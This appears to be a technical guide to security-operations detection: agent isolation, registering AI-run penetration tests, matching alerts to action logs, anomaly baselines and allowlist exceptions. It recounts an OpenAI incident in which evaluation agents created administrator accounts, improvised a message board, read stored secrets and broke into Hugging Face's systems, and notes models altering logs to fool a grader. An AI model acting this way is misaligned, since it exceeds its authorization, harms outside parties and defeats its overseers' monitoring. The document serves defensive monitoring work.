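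Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced similar features for agents in general. With session isolation, an agent works in its own Windows session under its own account, and Windows attributes everything it does there to that account. Process isolation is lighter and restricts an agent's access to files and networks within the user's environment. Microsoft recommends process isolation for coding agents because it responds faster, but promises to clearly separate human and agent activity only with session isolation.

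Intezer suggests running agents in a container or a virtual machine, which limits what they can reach and makes their behavior easier to distinguish. But OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container with full access, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

A separate account shows that an agent ran a command, but not whose instructions it was following, because an agent that obeys a malicious package still uses the same account. The account can still limit the damage, although Codex's sandbox accounts can read many of the developer's files because the agent needs them for its work. The browser decryption that Sophos observed relied on a key tied to the current Windows user, so the same command should fail under a sandbox account. The failed attempt would also be a much clearer alert than a successful one under the developer's account.

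## Marking the security team's own tests and AI agents

A penetration test is an authorized attack that looks for ways into a company's systems. Testers use real attack techniques, so they set off rules based on harmful acts as well as rules based on speed and breadth. For example, a company can forbid its coding agents to decrypt browser passwords, but it may pay a tester to do it. No behavior reliably separates a good test from an intrusion, so the security team's own tests are the hardest source of false positives to identify.

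Testers and attackers sometimes run the same software. TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* describes frameworks such as ARTEX, in which a language model carries out a penetration test, and reports that attackers now use them successfully. These frameworks rely on making many attempts of many kinds. If a tester and an intruder pointed the same framework at the same servers, their activity would look almost identical, and an analyst would need a record of who started each run to tell them apart.

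### Scanners, simulations and automated tests

A vulnerability scanner connects to many machines and checks them for known weaknesses, usually without exploiting them. It triggers breadth rules, but it normally runs on a schedule from a fixed address, so a SOC that knows about it can recognize it easily. Scanners that the SOC doesn't know about, like some of those at the supercomputing center, are the problem.

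Attack simulation software performs a chosen list of techniques, such as copying password hashes on a test machine, to test whether the company's defenses block or detect them. The SOC can work out which alerts to expect, and a missing alert means there is a gap in the defenses.

A penetration test is less predictable. The 2008 guide to security testing from NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as a loop in which testers who get into a system may install more tools and look for new targets from there. Nobody can list the resulting alerts beforehand, and there can be many of them. Outside penetration tests caused about 38% of the benign triggers that Yang and colleagues counted.

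AI is making such tests easier to repeat. *Picus launches autonomous penetration testing with controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a product that tries multi-step attacks in a customer's live environment, with a fully agentic mode in early access. Customers can set the scope, restrict destructive actions and stop the test with a kill switch. These controls limit the damage a test can do, but the steps they allow are still attacks and will raise alerts. OpenAI is working toward continuous testing by AI agents and urges other organizations to do the same. A company that used to get alerts from hired testers for two weeks a year could then get similar alerts every night.

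### Defensive agents

A SOC agent is an AI program that investigates alerts and sometimes responds to them. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes one that automatically contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts.

A security team's own AI agents can look like intruders. To find out whether a malicious file has spread, an agent might query 300 hosts in two minutes, which is enough to trigger most rules that flag contact with many hosts in a short time. If it then disables 20 accounts, the logs match the ATT&CK technique Account Access Removal, in which an attacker locks legitimate users out.

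The agent can also create work for itself. Suppose each investigation sets off k new alerts on average, and the agent investigates those as well. If A alerts come from other causes, then:

total alerts = A × (1 + k + k² + …) = A ÷ (1 − k), for k below 1

If the queries used to investigate each alert trigger an average of k new alerts, 40 original alerts become 80 in total when k is 0.5 and 400 when k is 0.9. If k reaches 1, the queue never empties. The security operations center (SOC) can break this loop by having its software attach the original case number to every query. Any alert caused by a query then joins the existing case instead of opening a new one.

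It is safer to keep the rules on for the SOC agent's account, and add one that fires when the account acts without a valid case number, than to exempt the account from all rules. An exemption would also stop the loop, but the account can search or disable machines across the whole company, and intruders do reach credentials of this sort. OpenAI found that its escaped agents read stored secrets on 19 July 2026, including sensor credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool.

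### Registering a test before it starts

Deconfliction means checking whether suspicious activity belongs to an authorized security test. It depends on information that the testers provide before they begin. TIBER-EU, for example, is a framework for simulated attacks on financial companies. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) tells testers to share, as far as they can, the infrastructure, domain names, file hashes and email addresses they will use. The people managing the test can then distinguish it from a real attack.

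The table shows what a register entry might contain for an invented AI-run test. Most of the fields come from the NIST and ECB guidance.

| Field | Example | Question for each alert |
|---|---|---|
| Source addresses | Two addresses that only the test uses | Did the activity come from one of them? |
| Accounts | One new account for each agent | Did one of these accounts perform it? |
| Time window | 22:00 to 02:00 | Did it happen during the test? |
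| Scope | 120 servers, excluding the payroll database | Was the target on the list? |
| Allowed and prohibited actions | May read a planted file; may not create accounts | Does the plan allow this action? |
| Run identifier | Run 0417, included in session names | Which night's test was it? |
| Contact | An engineer on call with access to the kill switch | Who can explain or stop it? |
| Action log | Location of the platform's own records | Did the test record this action? |

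NIST recommends creating separate administrator accounts for testers who need that level of access, never sharing them, and disabling or deleting them after the test. Separate accounts matter even more when many AI agents work at once, because a responder can't identify which run was responsible from a log entry that shows only a shared credential. At OpenAI, many research workloads used the same credential for an internal package server, from which agents downloaded software.

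Recurring tests also carry a run identifier. Without it, an analyst may match an alert to the right machine and account but to a test from the wrong night. The identifier does not prove that activity belongs to a test, because an intruder who sees the number can copy it.

NIST also wants the plan to state prohibited activities unambiguously. "Do not create accounts" is clearer than "Do no damage," which would leave an AI agent and the reviewing analyst to decide whether a new administrator account counts as damage. If another company owns part of the network, NIST says that company usually has to consent in writing as well.

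The contact needs the authority and the means to stop the test. The ECB requires contact details for every tester so that someone is always reachable. Trying the kill switch before the first run of an automated test would be sensible, because a test spread across many machines may not stop everywhere at once.

### Checking alerts against the action log

NIST says a tester's activity log helps an organization tell the tester's actions from a real adversary's. Each entry in a manually kept log should include at least the date and time, the tester's name, the machine used, the target, the tool, the command and any comments. An analyst who receives an alert looks for an entry that matches it on all the relevant points.

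Agreement on time alone means very little, because an automated test is nearly always doing something. Suppose an intruder has taken over the test's machine and attacks servers that the test also covers. The number of log entries that match one of the intruder's actions by accident is, on average:

m = r × 2d ÷ (T × K)

Here r is the number of test actions per second, d is the difference in time that the analyst accepts in either direction, T is the number of targets, and K is the number of kinds of action. If the actions are independent and evenly spread, the chance of at least one accidental match is 1 − e^(−m). For a test that performs one action every two seconds, across 120 servers and 20 kinds of action, the chances are:

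| What has to match | Within 30 seconds | Within 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Almost 100% | 86% |
| Time and target | 22% | 1.7% |
| Time, target and kind of action | 1.2% | 0.08% |

An analyst who matches only the time would dismiss nearly everything this intruder did. Requiring the same target and action as well reduces that risk by a factor of about 80, and accurate clocks reduce it further. The real risk would be higher if the intruder copied what the test was doing at that moment.

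The testing platform, not the AI agent it runs, should write the log. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to trick an automated grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the records its monitors used, because the models could not access those records.

A match shows that the test performed the action, but the analyst still has to check whether the plan allowed it. Suppose the invented test raises 90 alerts in one night:

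| Result of the check | Alerts | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| In the log and allowed by the plan | 84 | Record the run number and close |
| In the log, but the target was the payroll database | 3 | Stop the run and call the contact |
| In the log, but after 02:00 | 1 | Stop the run and find out why it continued |
| From the test's address, but not in the log | 2 | Investigate as a possible intrusion |

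The last two alerts could come from a logging fault or an intruder. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs simulated attacks on other organizations and compares their security events with its own testers' activity. CISA says this comparison pointed to unexpected behavior in the network or the possible presence of a real adversary.

NIST says testers who come across a real intruder should report it immediately, and recommends that they stop testing the systems involved. Stopping makes the investigation easier because the testers no longer add their own traces to the evidence.

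An attacker may also exploit what a test leaves behind. *Protecting Pentests* (McGrew, 2017) discusses weaknesses in penetration-testing tools and recounts reports of backdoors that testers left behind by accident. The register entry should therefore expire when the test ends. If an old testing tool becomes active two months later, its past use by a tester does not justify closing the alert.

### Suppressing test alerts or labeling them

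A SOC can suppress a test's alerts, or keep them and label them with the run number. NIST allows administrators to make monitoring systems ignore the testers' addresses if this suits the goals of the test. Suppression is reasonable for a weekly scan for missing software updates, since the scan isn't meant to test whether the SOC notices it. Even then, the suppression should cover only the scan's expected connections.

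Suppressing alerts defeats the purpose of a test that measures detection. Suppose a test uses 20 attack techniques, the company's rules detect 14, and analysts properly investigate eight of those. How much the company learns from the test depends on how it handles the alerts.

| Treatment | Learns that rules caught 14 | Learns that analysts investigated 8 | If an intruder uses the test's machine |
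|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the alerts | No | No | No alert |
| Label them for everyone | Yes | No | An alert that analysts may dismiss |
| Label them for the test's managers only | Yes | Yes | An alert that analysts treat as real |

Two tests that CISA ran at the same time show that an alert doesn't guarantee a response. At a government organization, CISA's testers compromised four workstations. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that endpoint software raised alerts there but the defenders didn't respond effectively, which CISA blamed partly on alert noise. At a water organization, the defenders quickly contained the first compromise. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that one SOC isolated the affected hosts within minutes, while the other never detected the breach. CISA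 could not have seen this contrast if both organizations had suppressed alerts from the testers' addresses.

TIBER-EU uses the third treatment in the table. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) puts a small control team in charge of the test and says nobody outside that team should know about it. A company that improperly reveals details to its defenders may not receive the official attestation for the test.

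The control team has to follow the defenders' response without giving the test away. Even visiting one of the testers' domains could alert the defenders. The ECB wants the team to stop an escalation only if it would harm the business or draw in outsiders who should not be involved, such as when the defenders are about to shut down critical servers or report a crime to the police. The leader of the control team then pauses the test and reveals as little as possible.

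Keeping a test secret takes a lot of work. If analysts spend ten minutes on each of the 90 alerts in the earlier example, they need 15 hours, or nine days of the example SOC's 100-minute daily allowance. The ECB estimates that the leader of a control team spends 10 to 30 hours a week on the attack phase, which lasts 14 or 15 weeks. That is 140 to 450 hours for one person. A company can't put this much work into keeping a nightly AI-run test secret. It could label the nightly alerts openly to measure its rules, and keep one or two tests a year secret to measure its analysts.

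If a SOC agent can read the register during a secret test, it may recognize the test and ignore it, so the company doesn't learn how the agent would handle a real attack. If nobody checks the register, the agent may isolate a critical server because of a simulated attack. One solution is to hide the register from the agent and record what it decides. A separate program, which only the control team can configure, would then check the register before any isolation takes effect.

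After the test, the defenders can look for attacks their rules missed. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) suggests searching all the log databases for each of the testers' steps, to find those that left a record but raised no alert. A team that suppressed its alerts could still do this if it kept the underlying logs, but it could not find out how its analysts would have responded to those alerts.

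### OpenAI's alerts in June and July 2026

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes how responders linked an alert to the right test and still missed an intrusion. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether AI models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It tested the models rather than the company's defenses, but it posed the same problem for people monitoring alerts as a test of those defenses would, because an authorized program was supposed to carry out attacks.

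| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Alert on a port sweep, a search for open services on a network | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity makes the internal package server unavailable | Staff begin to restore it |
| 5 July | Another alert | Responders find signs of an administrator-level compromise, take the server offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
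| 7 July | Security evaluations resume | OpenAI has added new restrictions to the server |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI doesn't yet know that its agents are responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Alert on unusual identity-related requests | Responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |

The port sweep on 27 June looked like a benign positive, and the responders correctly identified its source. But they had also found agents using the package server for purposes that it was not meant for and that the evaluation's authorization did not cover, including as an improvised message board. Agents had already created two administrator accounts on the server on the evening of 26 June. Comparing the server's accounts with the approved list on 27 June might have exposed the compromise eight days before the 5 July investigation did.

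OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. Outsiders also learned of the June alert late. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from the company's August conference talk, and its timeline has no entries between 26 June and the outage on 4 July.

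The on-call staff's advice is easier to criticize now than it was at the time. A port sweep is unsurprising in a test of hacking ability, and a team that stopped every run after such an alert would finish few evaluations. Stopping this run might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI intervened on 5 July, but agents regained internet access on 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed. The company accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

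The mistake was to treat authorization of the run as authorization of everything the agents did during it. A SOC can guard against this by requiring responders to record which run caused the activity and which part of the plan allows it before they close a test alert. On 27 June, the responders could have identified the run. If they had found nothing in the plan about using the package server as a message board, the case would have stayed open.

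The alert on 19 July did not lead to a full response for five hours and 34 minutes. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of a machine outside their test environment. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began to stop the runs, an agent solved the evaluation's exercise.

OpenAI has since introduced a time limit for alerts from the system that monitors its models' reasoning and actions. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is a false positive. The company is also building tools to halt evaluations by type, agent or task, and working on a way to end them automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

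Under the same limit, responders who saw the 19 July alert immediately would have had to pause the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets at 14:43. The limit might have made no difference on 27 June, because the staff had an explanation for that alert. If they had accepted "it's the evaluation" as proof of a false positive, the run would have continued.

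## Building baselines for automated identities

A baseline is a record of an identity's or group's normal activity, against which a detection team compares new activity. With a single threshold for the whole company, a speed rule fires on a busy pipeline every day but misses a quiet software robot that suddenly does ten times its usual work. Baselines let the team set a separate threshold for each. They work best for programs that repeat the same job, because small changes stand out against steady activity. They show only that activity is unusual, not that it is unauthorized, so a planned migration can raise an alert, while an intruder who stays close to the identity's normal activity may not.

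### Choosing the identity and the features

Teams should build baselines for long-lived entities. A build runner that exists for six minutes has no history, so they should record its activity under the pipeline or role it serves. In AWS logs, that means tracing temporary sessions back to the identities that started them. Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks*, did this for the CloudTrail logs of five organizations by matching access keys and session names.

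An identity can also be too broad for a single baseline. Suppose 36 pipelines share one role, and each averages 1,200 calls an hour with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 150. If they vary independently, the role's hourly total has a standard deviation of 150 × √36, or 900. If the alert is set at three standard deviations above the average, a thief using the role could make 2,700 extra calls in an average hour without triggering it. With a separate baseline for each pipeline, the limit would be 450.

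Missing identifiers cause the opposite problem by splitting one identity's history into pieces. When Canale removed each identifier from 30% of the events in his simulated company, false positives from baselines rose from 318 to 512 a day.

Five features cover most of what a pipeline does.

| Feature | Measure for a pipeline | Intrusion it can reveal | Ordinary change that also affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
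| Rate | Calls per run | Bulk copying of data | A larger release |
| Distinct targets | Servers or buckets per run | Spread to other machines | New servers |
| Action types | Kinds of operation | Reading secrets for the first time | A new build step |
| Destinations | Outside addresses contacted | Data sent to an attacker's server | A new package source |
| Order | Which operation follows which | A deployment without the usual tests | A rewritten build script |

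Of these baselines, the order of events produced the most false positives in Canale's simulation, at 14,000 a day across the company. He flagged an event if it was not among the ten most likely to follow the previous two. This detected 56% of the attacks involving services, jobs and other machine identities, compared with 38% for baselines of volume and novelty.

Features that group too many actions together can hide an attack. In one organization, Nandan and colleagues' model missed a person deleting a storage bucket through a browser. The account had already used that bucket in other ways, and the features barely distinguished the deletion from those earlier events. The researchers suggest a more sensitive threshold for known risky operations.

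### The learning period, the hour and the peer group

Published systems use very different learning periods. Canale's baselines started with 12 hours of simulated activity, while Nandan and colleagues trained on about 57 days. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with a default of 14 days. Two weeks is enough for a pipeline that runs 20 times a day, but a payroll job that runs once a month would look new every time.

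Comparing activity with the same hour on earlier days helps with scheduled work such as nightly backups, but it leaves little history for each comparison. Two weeks of logs provide only two values for each of the 168 hours in a week, too few for a reliable standard deviation. Ignoring the weekday provides 14 values for each hour of the day. When Canale had fewer than five values for an hour, he used data from the identity's other hours, then from its other database tables, and finally from other identities that read the same table.

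A peer group is a set of identities that do similar work, such as all the pipelines that deploy web services. It provides a baseline for new identities and can reveal an identity that has always behaved oddly. Grouping by department is convenient but may put a backup job and a test pipeline together because the same team owns them.

In *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling*, Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues (2022) measured how hours and peer groups affected Windows logins at a large company. They counted the different machines each of 7,504 users logged in to per hour, trained a model on 20 days of data and tested it on the next seven. The model raised an alert when a user's count exceeded the upper limit of a 99% prediction range.

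| Baseline | Share of observations flagged | Alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| One for everybody | 1.10% | About 690 |
| Separate for each hour and weekday | 0.70% | About 440 |
| Hour, weekday, login method and department | 0.60% | About 380 |
| Hour, weekday, login method and group with similar logins | 0.57% | About 360 |

Most of the improvement came from accounting for the hour and weekday. Grouping by behavior instead of department made little difference beyond that. The data contained no known attacks, so nobody can tell whether the better baselines removed only false positives. The study also excluded machine accounts, whose schedules may be more regular than people's.

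### Scoring new activity

The simplest score is the z-score, the number of standard deviations between a new value and the average:

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

Here x is the new value, μ the average and σ the standard deviation. One extreme run can greatly increase both μ and σ. Ghantasala and colleagues therefore compare a user with their peers using the median instead of the average, and 1.4826 times the median distance from the median instead of the standard deviation. The factor 1.4826 makes this measure match the standard deviation when values follow a bell curve.

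If a feature's normal values follow a perfect bell curve, 0.135% of them exceed a threshold of z = 3. For the example company's 20,000 daily sessions, that means 27 false positives a day from one feature, nearly three times its alert budget of ten. Real activity usually has more extreme values than a bell curve, so the actual number is likely to be higher.

A quantile threshold is based on how many alerts the SOC can review. If the SOC can review k alerts a day and the system scores N sessions a day, the threshold is the 1 − k/N quantile of past session scores. For ten alerts and 20,000 sessions, that is the 99.95th percentile. A pipeline with 280 past runs has too little data to estimate this percentile on its own, so the team has to combine scores from many identities.

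Rarity suits features that are names rather than amounts, such as an operation, a secret or a destination. Ghantasala and colleagues calculate it as:

rarity = −ln((n + 1) ÷ (N + K))

In this formula, n is how often the identity has used that value, N is its total number of events, and K is the number of different values. A value the identity has never used gets the highest score.

### A migration and a stolen token

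Suppose a pipeline makes an average of 1,200 calls per run, with a standard deviation of 150. One night, engineers use it for a planned migration. On another night, an attacker who has stolen the pipeline's token adds 90 calls that read secrets, and these appear in the log as part of the same run.

| Run | Calls | z-score | Result at a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average run | 1,200 | 0 | No alert |
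| Planned migration | 4,000 | 18.7 | False positive |
| Average run plus the thief | 1,290 | 0.6 | Missed intrusion |

No threshold on total calls can separate these cases, because the harmless run is much further from normal than the intrusion. Comparing action types works better. Suppose there are nine kinds of operation, and the pipeline has made 24,000 calls in its last 20 runs and has never read a secret. The thief's first call has a rarity of 10.1, compared with 1.4 for an operation that makes up a quarter of the pipeline's calls.

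If a pipeline normally reads 25 secrets a run, with a standard deviation of 3, an alert for new operations won't catch an attacker who uses it to read 90 more. A baseline for secret reads alone will, because the extra reads give the run a z-score of 30, even though they are invisible in the total operation count.

The team also has to decide which runs to add to the baseline afterwards. If it adds the migration to 19 ordinary runs, the average rises to 1,340 calls and the standard deviation to about 630. The alert threshold then rises from 1,650 calls to more than 3,200, so adding one false positive could hide a large theft the next night. If the team adds the thief's run, the rarity of reading a secret falls from 10.1 to 5.6 after a single night.

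### Baselines in Canale's simulation

Canale's simulated company had baselines in 16 areas, such as the applications a person used, the services a program called and the volume of data it read. The baselines flagged new combinations and unusual amounts. On their own, they found 56% of the attacks and raised 317 false positives a day. When limited to ten false positives a day, they found only 7% of the attacks.

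These baselines did not cover some logs in which data theft appeared only as a large volume. None of the methods that worked within the alert budget found these thefts, which were database exports, full table scans and large transfers between data centers. Canale then added baselines for database reads by identity, table and hour, and for transfers by type and hour, and compared them with versions that ignored the hour. Both fed a system that combined signals from linked people, machines and services.

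| Data theft | Cases | Found with hourly baselines | Found when ignoring the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database exports and scans | 25 | 22 | 22 |
| Transfers between data centers | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 39 | 29 | 24 |

The difference came entirely from the transfers. Backup traffic at night was about 30 times the daytime level, so a baseline that mixed all hours had a very large standard deviation and missed most of the thefts. It also raised ten false alerts, all on backups. The hourly version added no false positives. Canale wrote these baselines after seeing which attacks the system had missed, so the result shows that they can close a known gap but doesn't show whether they would find an unexpected kind of theft.

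A novelty baseline flags programs that nobody in the company has run before, which is useful only if new programs are uncommon. Canale's fusion therefore missed nearly all attacks that used new malicious programs once the company installed 300 harmless new ones a day.

Canale's remedy was to examine the program file itself with a machine-learning classifier trained on real malware. The classifier found 95% of these attacks with 1.6 false positives a day. When the company's harmless software had been built with development tools missing from the training data, false positives rose to 57 a day with 300 new programs and 539 a day with 3,000. A company using the classifier has to watch the alert rate whenever it changes how it builds software.

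### Results on real logs

Tests on real organizations' logs confirm that unusual activity is usually harmless. Nandan and colleagues built a detector from counts of each account's past activity to compare with their graph model. It added points for rarely used resources, services, operations and client programs, for errors, and for bursts of more than 50 events in five minutes. A burst added only 0.2 points and an alert required 0.5, so a burst alone could not trigger an alert.

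The graph model learned which accounts normally use which resources and updated its record as new events arrived. A cloud security expert reviewed the alerts that both methods raised in about three days across the five organizations. The totals were:

| Method | Grouped alerts | Judged no security risk | Medium risk or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts per account | 3,358 | 3,282 (98%) | 1 |
| Graph model | 1,066 | 942 (88%) | 10 |

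The graph model was better, but it still raised about 24 alerts a day in most organizations, more than twice the example SOC's budget. All four of its high or critical findings came from one organization, where accounts that probably belonged to people had connected cloud storage as a network drive. The expert reviewed only events that one of the methods had flagged, so the study provides no basis for estimating how many intrusions both missed.

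*Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (2017) describes a detector for abnormal programs. Security experts considered most of its alerts false positives, even though the programs met the experts' own definition of abnormal. The developers then added rules for activity that mattered to security, such as gaining administrator rights on infrastructure machines.

Ghantasala and colleagues tested their method on 16 million login events from LANL, the laboratory on whose records Canale's fusion also failed. They scored each user's activity by day, and 60 of the 13,102 user-days contained red-team activity. Using all its features, the method ranked the red-team days with an AUROC of 0.73, lower than the 0.76 from simply counting new destinations.

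The learning period also affected the number of alerts, although the threshold aimed for ten a day each time.

| Learning period | AUROC | Alerts a day | Red-team days found, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.775 | 16.3 | 10 |
| 14 days | 0.734 | 9.5 | 7 |
| 21 days | 0.696 | 5.9 | 7 |

The seven-day version found three more red-team days but also raised many more alerts, so this is weak evidence that shorter periods are better. The evidence is stronger that a threshold chosen from past scores may not produce the planned number of alerts. Removing the peer comparison raised the 14-day AUROC to 0.769. The laboratory's data contained no job roles, so the researchers had grouped users by activity. Peer groups based on known functions might do better.

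### New services, reorganizations and emergencies

Baselines become outdated as a company changes, though often slowly. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) found that only 1,357 of 42,875 sampled connections (3.2%) in one enterprise network had shifted from the previous month's pattern, but it notes that migrations and large business changes can cause much faster shifts. When Canale simulated a service launch, a reorganization and a holiday together, false positives from baselines rose from 317 to 393 a day, while those from rarity-weighted fusion rose from 30 to 35.

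A new service has no past to compare with, so its baseline can start from its peer group. Ghantasala and colleagues combine the two as follows, where n is the amount of history and κ controls how quickly the identity's own record takes over:

adjusted baseline = n ÷ (n + κ) × own baseline + κ ÷ (n + κ) × group baseline

Suppose κ is 20 runs, and a new pipeline averages 3,000 calls in a group that averages 1,200. Its adjusted baseline is only 1,560 after five runs and 2,100 after 20. A legitimate new pipeline that is busier than its peers can therefore cause false positives for weeks. A smaller κ shortens this period but gives an intruder who arrives early more influence over what counts as normal.

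New resources cause a related problem, because even an old account has no history with them. Nandan and colleagues found that newly created resources led to bursts of false alerts. They added a second model that checks only whether the account normally performs that kind of operation, regardless of the resource. An event raises an alert only if both models classify it as unusual, so an intruder who uses a familiar operation on an unfamiliar resource may escape detection.

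The best way to handle reorganizations and migrations is to record the expected actions and their number beforehand, then rebuild the affected baselines afterwards. For the example migration, the team could record that it expects 4,000 calls on one night but keep the alert for reading secrets. This adds work for the engineers who plan the change, and the false alert returns if they forget to report it or the migration runs late.

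Engineers repairing an unplanned outage may use systems they rarely touch, at hours they rarely work, often with extra permissions. An open incident and the on-call schedule can explain much of this activity. When Canale withheld the schedule from rules that relied on it, the rules' false positives rose from 67 to 76 a day. But activity that matches an incident and the schedule shows only that an emergency exists. An intruder who steals the on-call engineer's account during an outage would match too, so the SOC still has to check unusual harmful acts, such as creating a new administrator.

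### AI agents with no stable routine

Baselines are much weaker for an AI agent that chooses its steps as it works. Suppose ten runs of a coding agent make 40, 55, 60, 75, 90, 120, 150, 210, 300 and 600 calls. The average is 170 and the standard deviation is about 160. An intruder could add nearly 500 calls to an average run, almost three times the agent's total, before the z-score reached 3.

One remedy is to compare similar tasks. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes running an agent repeatedly to establish a "variance envelope", the range of behavior to expect in a given type of scenario. A company could establish a separate envelope for fixing a test, updating a package and reviewing code. The runs take computing time, and the company would have to repeat them whenever it changed the model or the agent's tools. The agent's response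 to an unusual request from a developer would still fall outside the range.

A baseline's usefulness also depends on which features it includes. One anomaly detector in *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) counted only how often an agent used each tool, so it could not detect the agent delegating work through increasingly long chains of other agents. Recording who delegated each task would reveal this, but only if every agent in the chain keeps the record.

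Fixed limits are more useful than a prediction of normal behavior for agents that vary too much to predict, even within one type of task. A team can find these agents with the check that Canale and Soulis recommend, which looks for both a model connection and command shells. The team can then limit each agent to an approved list of destinations and secrets, and raise an alert on anything else, even if the number of calls is normal. The drawback is maintenance, because developers will regularly need something that is not on the list.

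### Attacks present during the learning period

If an intruder is already active when the team starts recording, the intrusion becomes part of the baseline. In the pipeline example, a thief who adds 90 secret reads to every run raises the average to 1,290, and reading secrets no longer counts as a new action. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes the same weakness in the monitoring tools Wazuh and OpenSearch, whose statistical baselines may stop detecting abnormal behavior that persists.

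A baseline that updates continuously can also incorporate behavior from an attack that starts later. *From Admission to Invariants* reports a test in which an agent gradually changed how it used tools. The anomaly score rose to 0.388 at step 261 but fell to 0.270 by step 299 because the baseline had adapted to the new behavior.

Suppose a thief adds 20 calls to the example pipeline's first run after the theft, 40 to the second, 60 to the third and so on. If the baseline covers the latest 20 runs, the average z-score never rises much above 1, even though by the 60th run the thief is adding 1,200 calls, as many as the pipeline itself makes. With a fixed baseline from before the theft, the z-score would reach 3 at about the 23rd run.

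Fixed baselines, however, become less accurate as legitimate work changes. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) compared fixed and updated baselines on industrial control data. The average AUROC was 0.700 for a fixed baseline, 0.779 for one that always updated and 0.808 for one that updated only when a diagnostic test indicated that it should. The scoring left out the longest attack in each dataset, which probably favors continuous updates, since an updating baseline is most likely to learn a long attack as normal. *METANOIA* (2025) similarly warns that simply training a host-based detector on each new batch of activity reduces false positives from changed habits but makes the detector worse at catching intrusions.

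A practical compromise is to use an updating baseline for daily alerts and compare it monthly with a fixed one to find gradual changes. Someone then has to explain each large difference, including those caused by ordinary growth.

Ghantasala and colleagues also keep flagged events out of the baseline until an expert has reviewed them. This prevents a detected attack from being treated as normal, but it requires enough reviewers. If a system flags 317 harmless events a day and analysts can check only ten, the other 307 stay out of the baseline, and the legitimate changes behind them will keep raising alerts.

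Neither measure helps with an attack that nobody flagged before learning began. For that case, Nandan and colleagues lowered the target score for refused requests and unlikely client programs during training, even if those events were common, so that the model could still treat them as suspicious. A legitimate script with a broken permission would also keep looking suspicious until someone repaired it.

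### Attackers who stay within normal volume

An intruder who knows the baseline can avoid exceeding it. Pandey and colleagues simulated attackers who kept their request rate within 80% of the user's normal level, and others who studied a user for 72 hours, then copied the user's timing, pace and sequence of actions. Their system detected 83.9% of the copied behavior, the lowest rate among the four kinds of attack tested. The data were synthetic, so the exact rate is weak evidence of how well the system would work on a real cloud account.

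Real attackers also sometimes blend in with normal activity. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (2020) tested rules that compared logins with each user's history. The rules missed nine attacker sessions (22%), including some from places that resembled the user's usual locations. Ghantasala and colleagues found the same difficulty with staged attacks. Their anomaly score separated noisy attacks from normal activity with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, but reached only 0.64 for a few quiet logins to new machines at night.

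The best remedy is narrower baselines, such as one for each secret that a pipeline reads. Combining baselines can also help. In Canale's test, each attack produced three faint anomalies on the same person or service, a few hours apart. Rarity-weighted fusion detected 70% of these attacks, with 30 false positives a day.

However, more baselines create more opportunities for false positives. If the example company used ten independent features instead of one, each with a threshold of z = 3, it could expect about 270 threshold crossings a day from normal activity. To stay within the budget, it would have to raise the thresholds, which would let intruders deviate further from normal on every feature without crossing one.

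Even narrow baselines cannot detect a thief who uses the pipeline's token from its usual runner, reads only the secrets the pipeline normally reads, and keeps the number of calls within the usual range. The company can limit the damage by removing permissions the pipeline does not need. Engineers then have to update the pipeline's permissions whenever the job changes, and a missed update can stop a release.

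## Writing exceptions without hiding an attacker

An exception, also called an allowlist entry, is an instruction to suppress or downgrade alerts for a named actor or activity. Detection teams need exceptions because a few busy identities can produce nearly all of a rule's alerts. In the earlier example, 18 identities caused 385 of the breadth rule's 400 false positives a day. An exception hides more of an intruder's activity when it describes the permitted activity less precisely or when the intruder can match that description more easily.

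### The parts of an exception

A complete exception has eight parts. The table shows each part filled in for the configuration tool that changes 200 servers in ten minutes, and what happens if that part is left out.

| Part | Entry for the configuration tool | If the team leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The tool's service account, logging in from its control machine | The exception hides anyone who reaches the same servers |
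| Rule | The breadth rule on hosts | It also hides alerts on stolen passwords or new administrators |
| Permitted action | The ten approved tasks | It hides any command on those servers |
| Target | The 200 web servers | It hides a login to the payroll database |
| Time | The hour after an approved change starts | It hides use of the account on any night |
| Expiry | 90 days | It remains after the company retires the tool |
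| Owner | The team that runs the tool | Nobody can confirm that the entry is still correct |
| Treatment | Label the alert with the run number | Analysts don't know whether to expect an alert |

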